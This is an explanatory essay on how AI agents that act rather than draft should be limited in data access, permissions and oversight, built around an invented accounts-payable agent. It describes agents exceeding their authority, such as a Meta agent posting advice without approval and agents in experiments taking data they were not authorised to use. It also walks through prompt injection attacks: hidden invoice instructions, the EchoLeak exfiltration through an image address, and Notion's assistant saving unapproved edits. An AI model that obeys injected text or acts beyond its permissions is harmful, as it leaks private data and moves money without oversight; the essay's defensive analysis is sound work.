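# Data access, permissions and oversight when AI agents move from drafting to acting

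## What changes when a draft becomes an action

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out steps toward a goal by using software tools. Most agents that businesses now adopt run on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce new text in response to its input. A language model by itself can write a payment instruction but cannot pay anyone. It can do so once a developer connects it to a tool, a function in other software that the model can trigger by producing text in an agreed format, such as the payment function of an accounting system. Companies use these agents to write code, answer customers and handle routine office work.

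An organisation can use such an agent in two ways. In drafting mode, the agent's output has no effect until a person adopts it. For example, the agent writes an email and an employee sends it. In acting mode, the output takes effect without a person approving that particular output. The model, tools and written instructions can all stay the same, and moving from drafting to acting may only require switching off one confirmation step. But this also removes the work the person did at that step, and most of the hard questions about an agent's data, permissions and oversight arise from that loss.

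### Tools, permissions and injected instructions

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (version 1.5, 2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that deploy AI, lists the parts of an agent. The model does the planning. Instructions in ordinary language set the agent's role and limits, and a memory keeps information from earlier steps or sessions. Tools connect the agent to other systems, and protocols standardise how it exchanges messages with tools and other agents. For safety, the new version adds a layer of logging and monitoring, along with controls that include access limits, automatic guardrails and human approvals. Some tools let an agent scroll, click and type on a computer. Such a computer-use agent is not limited to a developer's list of permitted functions, so it can do whatever a person could do with the same computer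 and browser.

A tool's permissions determine what it can do in a given organisation. A permission is an authorised operation on a particular resource, such as reading one mailbox, and its scope is the range of operations, resources, amounts and time that the grant covers. To use its permissions, the agent presents a credential, a secret key or token that works for whoever holds it. Six government cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States warn in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026) that attackers can steal keys that never change, are shared by several agents or are poorly protected. They also urge least privilege, the principle that a user or program holds only the permissions its task needs. Their examples of excessive permissions are a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings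 when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Standing access is permission that stays in force between tasks.

Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, a weakness that ordinary business software lacks. It occurs when an agent wrongly treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. A supplier's invoice might, for example, include tiny, pale text telling automated readers to pay a different bank account. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned, as Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* reported, that many people mistake this for a new version of SQL injection, an old attack that puts database commands into a field meant for data. Programmers can stop SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately, but nobody has an equivalent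 for language models. Developers can scan for injection attempts, train models to rank instructions above anything in the data, or mark which text is data. According to NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, however, all of these methods try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two". The NCSC expects the risk to persist. In the passages The Record quotes, it advises managing the risk through design, build and operation, since no product will remove it.

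The NCSC suggests treating the model as a confused deputy, a program with high privileges that someone without them can manipulate into acting on their behalf. The six agencies illustrate this with an imagined procurement agent that has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to alter contracts and approve payments. This triggers no alerts because every entry in the audit log carries the identity of a trusted agent.

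### What an agent can do and how much it decides

IMDA separates two properties that people tend to run together. An agent's action-space is the full range of actions it can take, set by its tools and its permissions on them. Its autonomy is how far it decides for itself what to do within that range. IMDA illustrates the combinations with a software-engineering agent:

| | Smaller action-space | Larger action-space |
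|---|---|---|
| **More autonomy** | Searches and reads any file to diagnose a fault; cannot write to files or reach external systems | Browses the web, writes code, runs tests and deploys features and fixes independently |
| **Less autonomy** | Sees file listings; needs approval to read a specific file; cannot write to files or reach the web | Browses the web, reads and modifies files, but only with human approval at each step, under a fixed procedure, or both |

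An agent that can read files freely but cannot change them cannot break the product, however bad its choices, but it may read every password that a programmer left in a file. An agent that can change files but asks permission at each step could do a lot of damage, and preventing it depends on the person answering paying attention to each request.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) separate agency from autonomy in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay that IMDA cites. An agent that can only call a calculator has little "agency", their word for something close to action-space, but it has high autonomy if it runs in the background and works through large volumes of sums unsupervised. They argue that autonomy is a design decision. A very capable agent can consult its user before each step, and a mediocre one can run unattended on a simple, well-defined job. A better model therefore does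 not oblige anyone to move from drafting to acting.

IMDA treats both detailed instructions and human approval as lowering an agent's autonomy, while Feng et al. define autonomy only by the user's involvement. An agent that modifies files under a strict written procedure, with nobody approving the changes, falls in IMDA's lower row but would rank high under Feng et al.'s definition. That definition is more useful for deciding whether a draft has become an action, because a procedure narrows the agent's choices without requiring anyone to review the output before it takes effect.

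IMDA defines four levels of human involvement. Under "agent proposes, human operates", a person reviews and approves every action. Under "agent and human collaborate", the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment, and the person can pause it or take over at any time. Under "agent operates, human approves", the agent needs approval only for failures and critical steps, such as deleting a database or paying more than a predefined amount. Under "agent operates, human observes", the agent completes its task without asking for approval, and any audit happens afterwards. An approval gate is a point where the system cannot proceed until a person approves the specific action, so the levels differ largely in how many gates they have and where those gates are.

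Feng and his co-authors describe five roles for the user, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. The consultant gives feedback and direction but may have no way to take over. These terms are not settled and can mislead. In TechRadar's *Keeping control as AI agents gain autonomy*, an executive of the invoice software company Basware ranks agents as Advisor, Collaborator and Operator. His Operator is an agent that works independently within tested limits, whereas Feng's operator is a human whom the agent merely assists.

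Only the first of IMDA's levels is drafting mode throughout. In the middle two, the same agent drafts some things and does others. IMDA describes how Dayos, a Singapore company that automates office software, sorted the tickets its internal IT agent handles. The agent resolves about 60% of them, such as password resets, without an engineer, though the employee who raised the ticket confirms the result. For a further 30%, such as corrections to the way two systems exchange data, the agent writes a diagnosis and a proposed fix, and nothing runs until a qualified engineer approves it. It therefore makes more sense to apply the distinction between drafting and acting to each kind of output than to the whole product.

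### An accounts-payable agent

The running example is an invented company that receives 2,000 invoices a month. An agent reads each invoice, matches it to an order and a supplier record, and drafts a payment. A clerk compares the draft with the invoice and releases the payment from her own login. One draft in a hundred has the wrong amount, the wrong supplier, or an invoice the company has already paid. The clerk catches nine in ten of these errors.

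If N is the number of invoices, e the share of drafts that are wrong and c the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer catches, the expected number of wrong payments is

N × e × (1 − c) = 2,000 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.9) = 2 a month.

An agent that drafts 2,000 payments with a 1% error rate produces 20 wrong drafts. A clerk who reviews them stops 18, and 2 go out. If the company lets the agent release payments itself and changes nothing else, all 20 go out, even though the agent is no less accurate. To get back to 2 without a reviewer, its error rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.1%.

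A compromise similar to IMDA's third level would have the clerk check only large payments. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 invoices exceed the threshold, with the same error rate above and below it. The 1,800 smaller invoices yield 18 wrong payments. The 200 larger ones yield 2 wrong drafts, of which she catches 1.8 on average. That leaves 18.2 wrong payments, hardly better than the 20 made without a clerk. The result could be quite different if measured in money, since a few large invoices may carry most of the value. A company would have to look at its own ledger before deciding whether the threshold is worthwhile.

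The model is crude because it treats errors as independent, whereas an agent that misreads one supplier's invoice layout will probably misread it every time. A clerk who notices the first error in a batch will check the rest more carefully, but without her the whole batch goes through. The formula also leaves out that the company can use her eighteen rejections a month to estimate roughly how often the agent is wrong. Once payments go straight out, the company finds out about errors from suppliers who complain, and suppliers who were overpaid may not complain.

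### The missing reviewer

The case for treating the change of mode as a serious one can be set out in four steps.

1. In drafting mode, effects on the world pass through a person, who acts on her own authority.
2. That person filters out errors, injected instructions and effects that lie outside the task.
3. When the person leaves the process, nothing replaces the filter by default.
4. An organisation that still needs the filtering must therefore move it into limits on access and into other forms of oversight.

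Authority comes first because limits on it hold even when judgement fails. The principal of an action is the person, organisation or system identity on whose authority it happens. When the clerk releases a payment, she uses permissions the company gave her, and these have limits. For example, she may be able to pay only up to a certain sum and be unable to edit a supplier's bank details. However strange a draft is, she can't use it to do more than her permissions allow. When the agent acts, the company delegates some of its authority to it, and the limit becomes whatever the agent's credential allows. The imagined company in the six agencies' procurement scenario grants broad access "to reduce friction", which is a believable motive.

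The clerk filters out accidental errors, injected instructions and effects outside the task, but she is not equally good at all three. The figure of nine in ten is for accidental errors. She can catch an injected instruction without finding the hidden text, because she only has to notice that the bank account on the draft differs from the one on file. But someone who plants an instruction will try to make the resulting payment look ordinary, so she probably catches a smaller share of these. Effects outside the task are the easiest for a person to refuse and perhaps the easiest to forget about when that person is removed. In the agencies' hypothetical example, an agent has broad write access so that it can install security patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions cover both. A technician given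 the same request would have some reason to ask why anyone wanted the logs deleted.

The most disputable step in this argument is the claim that nothing replaces the filter by default. Some evidence supports it. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that works through chat applications, launched with limited security controls, and IMDA describes its configurations as permissive by default. The agencies observe that organisations often grant permissions too broadly at the design stage. The Basware executive complains that many companies have let default settings determine an agent's real limits, though his firm stands to gain from selling them an alternative.

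Accounting systems already restrict what each role can do, many refuse a second payment on the same invoice number, and banks have their own checks. These controls remain when the clerk is removed, but whether they make up for her depends on how many of the same errors they catch. If an automatic check stops a random half of all wrong payments, it does so in drafting mode too. One wrong payment then goes out each month with the clerk and 10 without her, so removing her still multiplies the errors by ten. If the check instead stops exactly the 18 errors the clerk used to stop, 2 wrong payments go out in either mode, and removing her adds none. Real systems lie somewhere between, and few organisations are likely to know where, because until now they have had no reason to ask which errors only the clerk was catching. It is therefore safest to limit the third step to the claim that the remaining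 controls were built around a human user and that no one has shown they catch what she caught.

Better models would also reduce accidental errors. A tenfold improvement in the agent would bring the company back to two wrong payments, even without a clerk. It would help less against prompt injection, because an attacker chooses the invoice and can keep trying. It would not reduce the maximum damage that a badly scoped credential allows.

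Employing the clerk may cost more than the 18 extra wrong payments. The company need not keep her, but it should decide what happens to her work, even if it decides to accept the losses. Official advice differs on how much agents should be allowed to do. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale and concentrates on limiting the risk, although it advises against using unmodified OpenClaw in systems that handle financial transactions. The six agencies say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, that advice would permanently limit the invented company's agent to drafting.

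### Four cases that strain the definitions

About 95 drafts reach the clerk each working day, nearly all of them correct. Suppose that after a few weeks she stops reading them and approves every one. The system is still formally in drafting mode, because each payment waits for her click, but c is zero and 20 wrong payments go out each month. IMDA considers automation bias, the habit of trusting a system because it has usually been right, a bigger concern as agents become more capable. The Basware executive describes people who face a few hundred unexplained recommendations by lunchtime and simply click.

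Even when the clerk is inattentive, the payments still run on her login and within her limits. An injected instruction to rewrite the supplier file fails because neither she nor the agent has permission to do that. The company is therefore about as exposed as it would be with an unsupervised agent whose credential is as narrow as hers, and much less exposed than with one whose credential is broad. Approval counts as review only if the person sees the effect before it happens, has enough information and time to judge it, and is free to stop it. Review can also be partly effective, as when a clerk catches half the errors and lets 10 wrong payments through.

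Web search is also hard to classify, because it looks like reading but sends the words of the query to a third party. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) tested how much those words reveal, using 1,001 chained questions. An agent could answer most of them only by going back and forth between private company documents and the public web. A second language model then saw only the agent's web queries, in order, and tried to infer private facts. With one small open model as the agent, it recovered at least part of a private fact in 34.0% of runs. In the paper's example, an agent searches twice for a fictional retailer's growth in online traffic in 2020, and its next query, on a different subject, contains the figure 15%. Someone who sees all three queries can infer that traffic grew by 15%.

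That percentage is not a forecast for a real office. The documents were synthetic and came from only three company settings, the questions were designed to make web searches depend on private facts, and the observer saw every query, a setup described in the paper as a stress test. A language model also did the scoring, and no person checked each verdict. The experiment does show that confidential facts can leak without anyone sending a document. It is also evidence against relying on a person to approve each search, since any single query may be harmless even when the series as a whole reveals a confidential fact.

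A cruder version of this has happened in a consumer product. Text that people had typed into ChatGPT turned up in Google Search Console, a service that shows website owners which searches led to their pages. Heise's *ChatGPT prompts apparently appeared in Google Search Console* relays an explanation from Packer, who wrote up the discovery, that ChatGPT was apparently running web searches that contained users' own words. OpenAI would not confirm this explanation but said that it had fixed an error. According to TechSpot, it also said that only a small number of queries had leaked. Packer stressed that nobody had clicked "share". The equivalent for the accounts-payable agent is a web search on whether a named supplier has changed its bank or become insolvent, which the agent has already run by the time the clerk sees the draft payment.

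A draft can also become an action when other software picks it up. For example, an agent might save proposed payments in a folder whose contents an older, forgotten program sends to the bank each night. The money then moves even though the agent only drafted the payments. In *Notion AI* (January 2026), the security firm PromptArmor described a real flaw of this kind in the document application Notion. Notion's assistant asked users to approve its edits but saved them before the users answered. Hidden instructions in an uploaded file could therefore make the assistant save an edit that caused the user's browser to send the document's contents to an outside server, even if the user then rejected the edit. Notion fixed the saving of unapproved edits that same month. PromptArmor also reported a related problem in Notion's email assistant, where displaying a draft could be enough to leak data.

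In the last case, somebody follows an agent's advice without checking it. The Information reported that an engineer at Meta asked an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted an answer there without the engineer's approval. The answer was meant only for the engineer, according to Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta*, which cites The Verge. An employee then acted on the answer, which was wrong, and for about two hours engineers could see sensitive company and user data that they were not authorised to see. Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", its second-highest grade according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, and said that no user data had been mishandled. According to Futurism, a spokesperson emphasised that the agent had made no technical changes itself.

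That statement seems accurate, but it settles less than it appears to. The forum post was an action because it took effect without anyone approving it. A person then made the change that exposed the data, on their own authority, which formally amounted to adopting a draft. But the post had bypassed the engineer who was supposed to read it first, and the employee who relied on it evidently did not catch the mistake. Had the agent been unable to post, the bad advice would have had to get past two people instead of one. Responsibility for the exposure is a separate question with its own legal tests.

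### Where the boundary lies

In each of these cases, the trouble begins when an effect occurs without effective review. That is the useful boundary between a draft and an action, and product labels such as "assistant", "copilot" or "draft" do not show where it lies. The formal definition of drafting mode, no effect until a person adopts the output, is a good first test because an organisation can check it by looking at how the software works. Notion's assistant and the forgotten payment program fail that test. The clerk who no longer reads passes it, so detecting the problem requires a different check, such as adding known errors to her queue and counting how many she sends back.

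One problem with drawing the line this way is that almost everything an agent does has some effect, even if it only writes a log entry or uses a little of the company's computing budget. Nobody needs to review those effects. The ones that matter are those a competent employee would have needed permission for, such as moving money, altering a record others rely on, or telling an outsider something confidential. People will disagree about borderline cases, and because the line depends on how well someone reviews, it will move as workloads change.

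Even in the first month, when the accounts-payable company would say its agent only drafts, the agent looks up suppliers on the web and may keep the text of past invoices, including bank details, in its memory. The clerk reviews payments before release, to the extent that she reads them, and saved drafts are harmless as long as no other program collects them. But no one reviews the web lookups or the stored text at the time, in drafting mode or afterwards, so any limits on them have to be in place before the agent prepares its first payment.

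## What data the agent may read, keep and pass on

The agent in the running example can expose a supplier's record just by reading it, even though the lookup changes nothing. A language model can use a record only after software copies it into the model's context, the text the model processes to produce its next output. From then on, the record can turn up in an answer, a web search or a payment reference. If the model runs on an outside provider's servers, a copy has already left the company.

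The harm a read permission can cause depends on what else the agent can do. An agent that has read the whole supplier file but cannot send or write anything can at worst reveal it to the person asking, who may have no right to see it. If the agent also has web search, it can send a supplier's bank details outside the company, by accident or because somebody planted an instruction. If it has write access, it can copy a false statement from a document into the accounts. Giving an agent new capabilities can therefore increase the risk of a read permission it already has.

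### Four questions about data

"Access to data" covers four decisions, and a company can get one right and another wrong.

- **What may the agent retrieve?** Its credential determines which mailboxes, files and tables it can open.
- **What enters the model's context?** A program can fetch a full supplier record and show the model only the supplier's number and payment terms.
- **What persists in memory?** Some products save notes or whole documents from one session and load them into later ones.
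- **What may leave, and to whom?** Recipients include search engines, other agents and whoever reads the agent's answer, as well as the people it emails.

Three principles help to answer them. Data minimisation limits the amount of data. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) defines it for agents as using potentially sensitive information only when the task needs it. An agent may use someone's social security number to file her taxes but not to buy her groceries. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar test earlier, when the agent first obtains the data. An item counts as necessary only if the agent could not complete the task correctly without it, which excludes anything that only offers confirmation or background. The accounts-payable agent needs past invoice numbers to spot duplicates, but not the invoices themselves.

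As a design rule, purpose limitation ties each data source to named tasks and refuses it to others. The agent may read payment histories to match invoices, but if a sales manager asks it which suppliers look short of cash, those histories should be unavailable, even though the agent's credential could open them and the manager works for the same company. European data protection law contains versions of both principles, and a company can also apply them to commercial data that the law does not cover.

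Contextual integrity, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, is the idea of judging a flow of information by whether it fits the setting the information came from. A supplier gives the company its account number to receive payment, so it fits the setting to pass the number to the bank but not to a rival supplier. A label on the number couldn't capture this difference, because the number is the same in both cases. In an example from *AgentDAM*, a user asks an agent to comment on a proposed code change, using a conversation between colleagues. The conversation also mentions that one of them, Rachel, will soon be away, and the agent includes this in its comment. The agent had a good reason to read the conversation, but not to mention Rachel's absence in the comment.

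### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

An agent is most dangerous when it has access to private data, reads content an attacker can influence, and can communicate with the outside world, the programmer Simon Willison argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). An attacker can then steal the private data through prompt injection, a term Willison coined. Even loading an image or offering a link for the user to click counts as outside communication. Email access supplies two of the three elements, since a mailbox holds private messages and anyone can write to it.

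Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found such flaws, and says the vendors usually fixed them by blocking the route by which data could leave. Someone who connects tools from several makers cannot count on such a fix, because no single vendor controls the combination.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the warning into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse injected instructions, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

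- **[A]** it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- **[B]** it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- **[C]** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs to read untrusted input, access private data, and change state or communicate externally should not run autonomously. Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a record or an account balance. A person or some other reliable check must approve what such an agent does. Meta's example is an email assistant that reads a spam message telling it to forward the contents of the inbox. To avoid combining all three capabilities, the developer can let the assistant read only mail from trusted senders, run it without access to real data, or let it send messages only to trusted recipients or only after a person has checked the draft.

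In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed the addition of state changes because his own formula covers only data theft. He soon added that Meta's diagram marked untrusted input plus the power to change state as safe, even though this pair can do harm without any private data. An agent that sees only incoming invoices but can add entries to a purchase log could fill the log with false ones. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and warns that a compliant design can still fail if, for instance, a user blindly confirms a warning.

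The accounts-payable agent breaks the rule even in its first month, when it only drafts payments. It reads invoices from outside, sees the supplier file, and runs web searches without the clerk's approval. Moving to acting mode adds a second form of C that can move money.

A company that keeps all three properties may not be able to rely on blocking injections. Willison summarises a study in which fourteen researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking (persuading a model to break its own rules). Attack success rates against most of the defences were originally reported as near zero, but when the researchers could adapt their methods to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A fraudster who sends invoices would probably succeed less often because he gets less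 feedback than the researchers did, but he can keep trying.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their own emails and files. In January 2025 the security start-up Aim Security reported to Microsoft that an outsider could make Copilot leak confidential data. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of the flaw, notes that Copilot could not send an email by itself.

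The attacker emailed an employee a message containing instructions for Copilot, written to look like ordinary business text. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve that email together with internal material. The instructions led Copilot to put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software then fetched the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker without the employee clicking anything. Microsoft had a detector for injected instructions, a filter for outside links and a list of approved sites for loading images, but the researchers got past all three.

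INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. That score measures how bad an attack could be, and there is no sign that one took place. Microsoft told Fortune that it had fixed the problem before it affected any customers (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). The fix took five months, partly because Microsoft found further problems in May after a first attempt in April. Aim's co-founder said he would be "terrified" to deploy agents. His remark carries somewhat less weight because Aim sells protection against such attacks, but Microsoft confirmed the flaw.

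EchoLeak is good evidence that an assistant that only gives answers can still leak data. Of the four questions, the company could have settled the one about retrieval correctly, since Copilot read only what the employee was entitled to read, but the controls on what data could leave failed. A designer checking Copilot's list of tools for property C would have found no way to send a message, because the data left through the software that displayed the answer. Notion's email assistant had a similar flaw, in which displaying a draft could be enough to leak data. An inventory of outbound channels therefore has to include anything the software loads when it displays the assistant's output.

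Copilot still had flaws after Microsoft's repair. In June 2026 The Next Web reported that the security firm Varonis had found SearchLeak, a chain of three bugs in Copilot's enterprise search. The bugs could have exposed emails, calendar entries and files, although this time the victim had to click a link.

### Why withdrawing access does not clean a session

Changing an agent's permissions affects only what enters its session next, so the session remains tainted by everything that has already entered it. Suppose the accounts-payable agent reads a suspicious invoice at nine o'clock and the company cuts off its access to incoming mail at ten. An instruction in the invoice can still take effect at eleven, because the model produces each step from the session's whole context, which still includes the invoice. Similarly, revoking access to the supplier file stops new lookups, but any private data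 the agent has already read stays in the context.

The order in which an agent takes these steps therefore matters. Meta describes a safe one-way switch, in which an agent first browses the web without access to private data, then loses its ability to communicate, and only then opens internal systems. The agent may well have picked up an injected instruction from the web, but it can no longer send out the private data it reads. If it instead reads the supplier file before going online, the records are still in its context, and an injected instruction could make it send them out.

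Starting a fresh session removes untrusted text from an agent's context. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) considers a user who asks an agent to comment on a software issue and then to summarise it. According to the paper, resetting the context between the two tasks and working out new permissions is secure, but the agent may lose information that it could have used. Having the old session write a summary for the new one does not safely solve this, because an injected instruction can get into the summary. The paper describes adjusting permissions safely while untrusted text remains in the context as an open research problem.

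The company's agent handles about 95 invoices a day. If it processes them in one long session and one malicious invoice is equally likely to be anywhere in the queue, on average 47 invoices will come before it and 47 after. Its hidden instruction could steal data from the earlier invoices and distort payments on the later ones. With a new session for each invoice, there are no other invoices in the session to affect. The agent loses whatever it might have learned from the day's earlier invoices, which shouldn't be much for routine matching.

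### What the agent remembers

If an agent can freely choose what to save, memory undoes the benefit of fresh sessions. An instruction saved from an invoice can return a month later, when nobody connects it with that invoice. One of the eleven real attacks that Christodorescu and colleagues examine targeted ChatGPT's long-term memory. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) warn in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* that an agent with memory can also accidentally bring up sensitive data from earlier sessions that is irrelevant to the current task.

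In one proposed design, a persistent agent holds the user's profile and never deals directly with external services. For each task, it creates a temporary agent to deal with them. A filter called a data minimiser decides which parts of the profile the temporary agent receives, and a second filter checks what that agent returns. The system then deletes the temporary agent. If an outside service injects an instruction, this deletion should remove it, provided the second filter has kept it out of the answer passed to the persistent agent.

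Memory also needs a retention period, a set time after which the system deletes what it has stored. If the accounts-payable agent saves whole invoices, their bank details can stay in its memory after the company has deleted the supplier from its own records. The details can also go out of date, and the agent may then draft a payment to an account the supplier has closed. Other information is useful to remember, such as that a certain supplier prints its total on page two. The company could let the agent save notes like this in a fixed form, each with a source and an expiry date, and have it look up everything else when needed.

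### An invoice with a hidden instruction

Suppose a supplier's invoice contains instructions in tiny, pale text for the agent to pay a new bank account and run a web search that includes the company's unpaid balances. The company could redesign its process in several ways.

| Redesign | Property removed | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept invoices only through approved suppliers' logins | A: untrusted input | An attacker who takes over a supplier's login can still insert text |
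| Let one session read the invoice, without the ledger or supplier file, and pass fixed fields to a second session | B: private data, in the session that reads the invoice | The fields can contain false values |
| Switch off web search and email, and have the clerk release every payment | C: outside communication and changes of state | The draft can be wrong and the clerk can miss it |
| Keep all three, and have the clerk approve every search and payment | None; supervision takes its place | She may approve without reading, and a series of harmless-looking searches can still reveal a secret |

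The second redesign does most to protect the supplier file while keeping the work automatic. The first session reads only the invoice and produces a supplier number, an invoice number, a date, an amount and a bank account. An ordinary program checks that each value has the right form. The second session receives those values, looks up the order and the supplier record, and prepares the payment. This session has access to the balances but never receives the pale text, so the instruction to run a search cannot reach it. This works only if every field is narrow, because a free-text field for "remarks" would let the whole instruction through. Designs that separate instructions from data take this approach further.

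The false account number still gets through because it isn't an instruction but a valid account number in the field meant for one. Format checks will catch a mistyped digit, but a fraudster's account is real and will pass. If the second session pays whatever account the field contains, the company loses the money even though the separation worked. The fraudster doesn't need hidden text or an AI agent to try this, because he can print the false number in plain sight, as people who forge paper invoices do.

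The company can guard against this by checking every value an attacker could control against a source the attacker can't. It can compare the amount with its purchase order and pay only the account already in its supplier file. The payment process then doesn't need the account number from the invoice, so data minimisation would mean dropping that field. When a supplier changes banks, the company needs a separate procedure, such as calling the supplier on a phone number it already has. The agent should not have permission to change the supplier file based on an invoice.

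### Experiments on agents that choose their own data

A company could rely on the agent to follow an instruction to take no more data than it needs. Researchers have tested this in several ways, mostly with invented records and no attacker.

Zharmagambetov and colleagues tested whether agents pass on sensitive information unnecessarily, using 246 tasks on working copies of a discussion forum, a shopping site and a software development platform. Each task came with a document, such as an email thread, that mixed relevant facts with sensitive ones the task did not need. A program checked whether the agent had completed the task, and a language model judged whether what the agent typed or posted included any unnecessary sensitive fact. With standard settings, most of the agents leaked in between 12% and 46% of cases. Having a language model filter the document beforehand was ineffective. Privacy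 instructions that had the agent reason step by step reduced leaks significantly and barely affected how many tasks it completed. Asking a model directly whether it would be right to disclose something made it look more careful than it was when carrying out tasks.

*PrivacyPeek* measured how much unnecessary personal data agents obtain. In each of its 1,182 cases, the agent could finish the task using no more than a minimum set of data that the researchers had defined in advance. In one case, an agent needed two laboratory values from a patient's record and could request either those two fields or every field, including the patient's national identity number and home address. Ten agents obtained unnecessary personal data in 7% to 52% of cases. Zhang, Han and colleagues also instructed five agents to avoid certain kinds of unnecessary access, which reduced the rate for all five, but only to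 between 57% and 76% of its original level. They observe that deleting data from the context later can make it harder to recover but cannot undo the fact that the agent obtained it.

The models dated from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. More capable models would not necessarily take less unnecessary data, since among these ten the agents that completed more tasks also tended to take more of it. However, ten is a small sample, and there was a clear exception to this pattern. GPT-5.1 completed 85.7% of the tasks and took unnecessary data in 20.6% of cases, while Claude Sonnet 4 completed 86.5% and did so in 52.0%.

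*PrivacySkills* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) offered agents a choice of sources for the same fact, whereas in *AgentDAM* the user had already handed over the document and *PrivacyPeek* tested how much agents took. For example, an agent booking a ride from an airport could find the arrival terminal by asking the user, checking a public flight page or opening the user's private travel account, which also contained passport details. Across 55 tasks, five open-weight models used the confidential source in 30% of completed runs on average. When the user was unavailable, the figure rose to 45%, although the public source would still have been enough. This increase matters for a company moving its agents from drafting to acting, because fewer people will be available to answer the agents' questions.

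A general instruction to prefer the least intrusive source lowered the 30% figure by about one percentage point. Labels stating each source's intrusiveness lowered it by seven points, and combining the instruction with the labels lowered it by fifteen. By contrast, Zhang, Han and colleagues found that five of their ten agents disclosed more in cases where the sensitive text carried a confidentiality warning. The cases with warnings were different from those without, so something else about them may explain the result. The agent in *PrivacySkills* also saw the labels before choosing a source, while the warnings were inside text the agent had already opened.

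Instructions also give only partial protection when someone is trying to exploit the agent. *GapLeak* (2026) distinguishes what an agent is authorised to use from what it can reach. When agents lacked information they needed, they turned to more sensitive sources they were not authorised to use. Manipulated guidance on a website then induced them to disclose what they had gathered. Telling agents to observe least privilege reduced the disclosures only partly, and they completed fewer tasks. *AgentDAM* found a more favourable trade-off, perhaps because its tests had no attacker and did not make agents search for missing information.

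The alternative is to restrict the data before the agent sees it. *Minim* (2026) describes a purpose-built filter that runs on the user's side and removes parts of a web page. It let through 12.0% of the page's elements, compared with 27.6% for a small general-purpose language model, and had about half the leakage score (0.101 against 0.206). A much larger general model brought only marginal gains. *AgentDAM*'s failed filter was also a general model, so the two results are compatible. A purpose-built filter can work where a prompt does not, but it still lets some sensitive material through.

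### The case for wide access

Many people who build agents would object that agents are useful because they have wide access. For example, an assistant with access only to an invoice and the order will recommend paying for a delivery that the warehouse rejected last week, while one with access to the whole mailbox will detect the rejection.

Part of this objection overstates how much data good work requires. In *PrivacyPeek*, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 completed almost the same share of tasks, though one took unnecessary data far less often than the other. The tasks were designed so that the minimum data would always be enough, so the comparison favours minimisation more than one in an ordinary office would. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) similarly found that people could often reveal less in their prompts without getting worse answers, especially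 with more capable models. But the models were poor at predicting which details they could do without.

That last result supports the stronger part of the objection, that the minimum may exist without anyone knowing in advance what it is. In the case of the rejected delivery, nobody would list warehouse emails among the things needed to pay an invoice. Christodorescu and colleagues argue more generally that an ordinary app has a fixed purpose and a developer who can set its permissions beforehand, while an agent's needs become clear only when someone gives it a task, and can change as it works.

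A company can give the agent narrow access at first and let it ask for more. Zhang, Su and colleagues propose that when the data minimiser withholds data, the agent may have to obtain a justification from the user before the system releases it. Suppose that 5% of the company's 2,000 monthly invoices need a record outside the usual set. The agent would then make 100 requests a month, or about five a working day, and would process the other 1,900 invoices without the extra data. At 50%, it would make nearly 50 requests a day, and the clerk would probably start granting them without checking. The company would then do better to widen the usual set, for example by adding a field that says whether the warehouse accepted the delivery, which is all the agent needs from those emails.

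An assistant that searches everything an employee has ever written, as Copilot does, needs broad access to private data from the start. The company therefore has to keep B and restrict A, by keeping outside email out of the search, or C, by preventing answers from loading anything from the internet. After EchoLeak, according to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft reportedly added options to stop Copilot from drawing on external messages in certain contexts. Companies that use these options lose some useful answers, because customers and suppliers also write from outside.

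## How narrowly permissions can be drawn

Restricting the data that the accounts-payable agent can read limits what it can reveal. Once the agent releases payments itself, the company also has to decide how much money it can send, to whom and when. The company could give the agent a login as broad as the finance director's, or a credential that only lets it pay a specific amount to one supplier on a single afternoon. Narrower permissions reduce the damage an error or an attacker can do through the agent, but make it more likely that the agent cannot finish its work.

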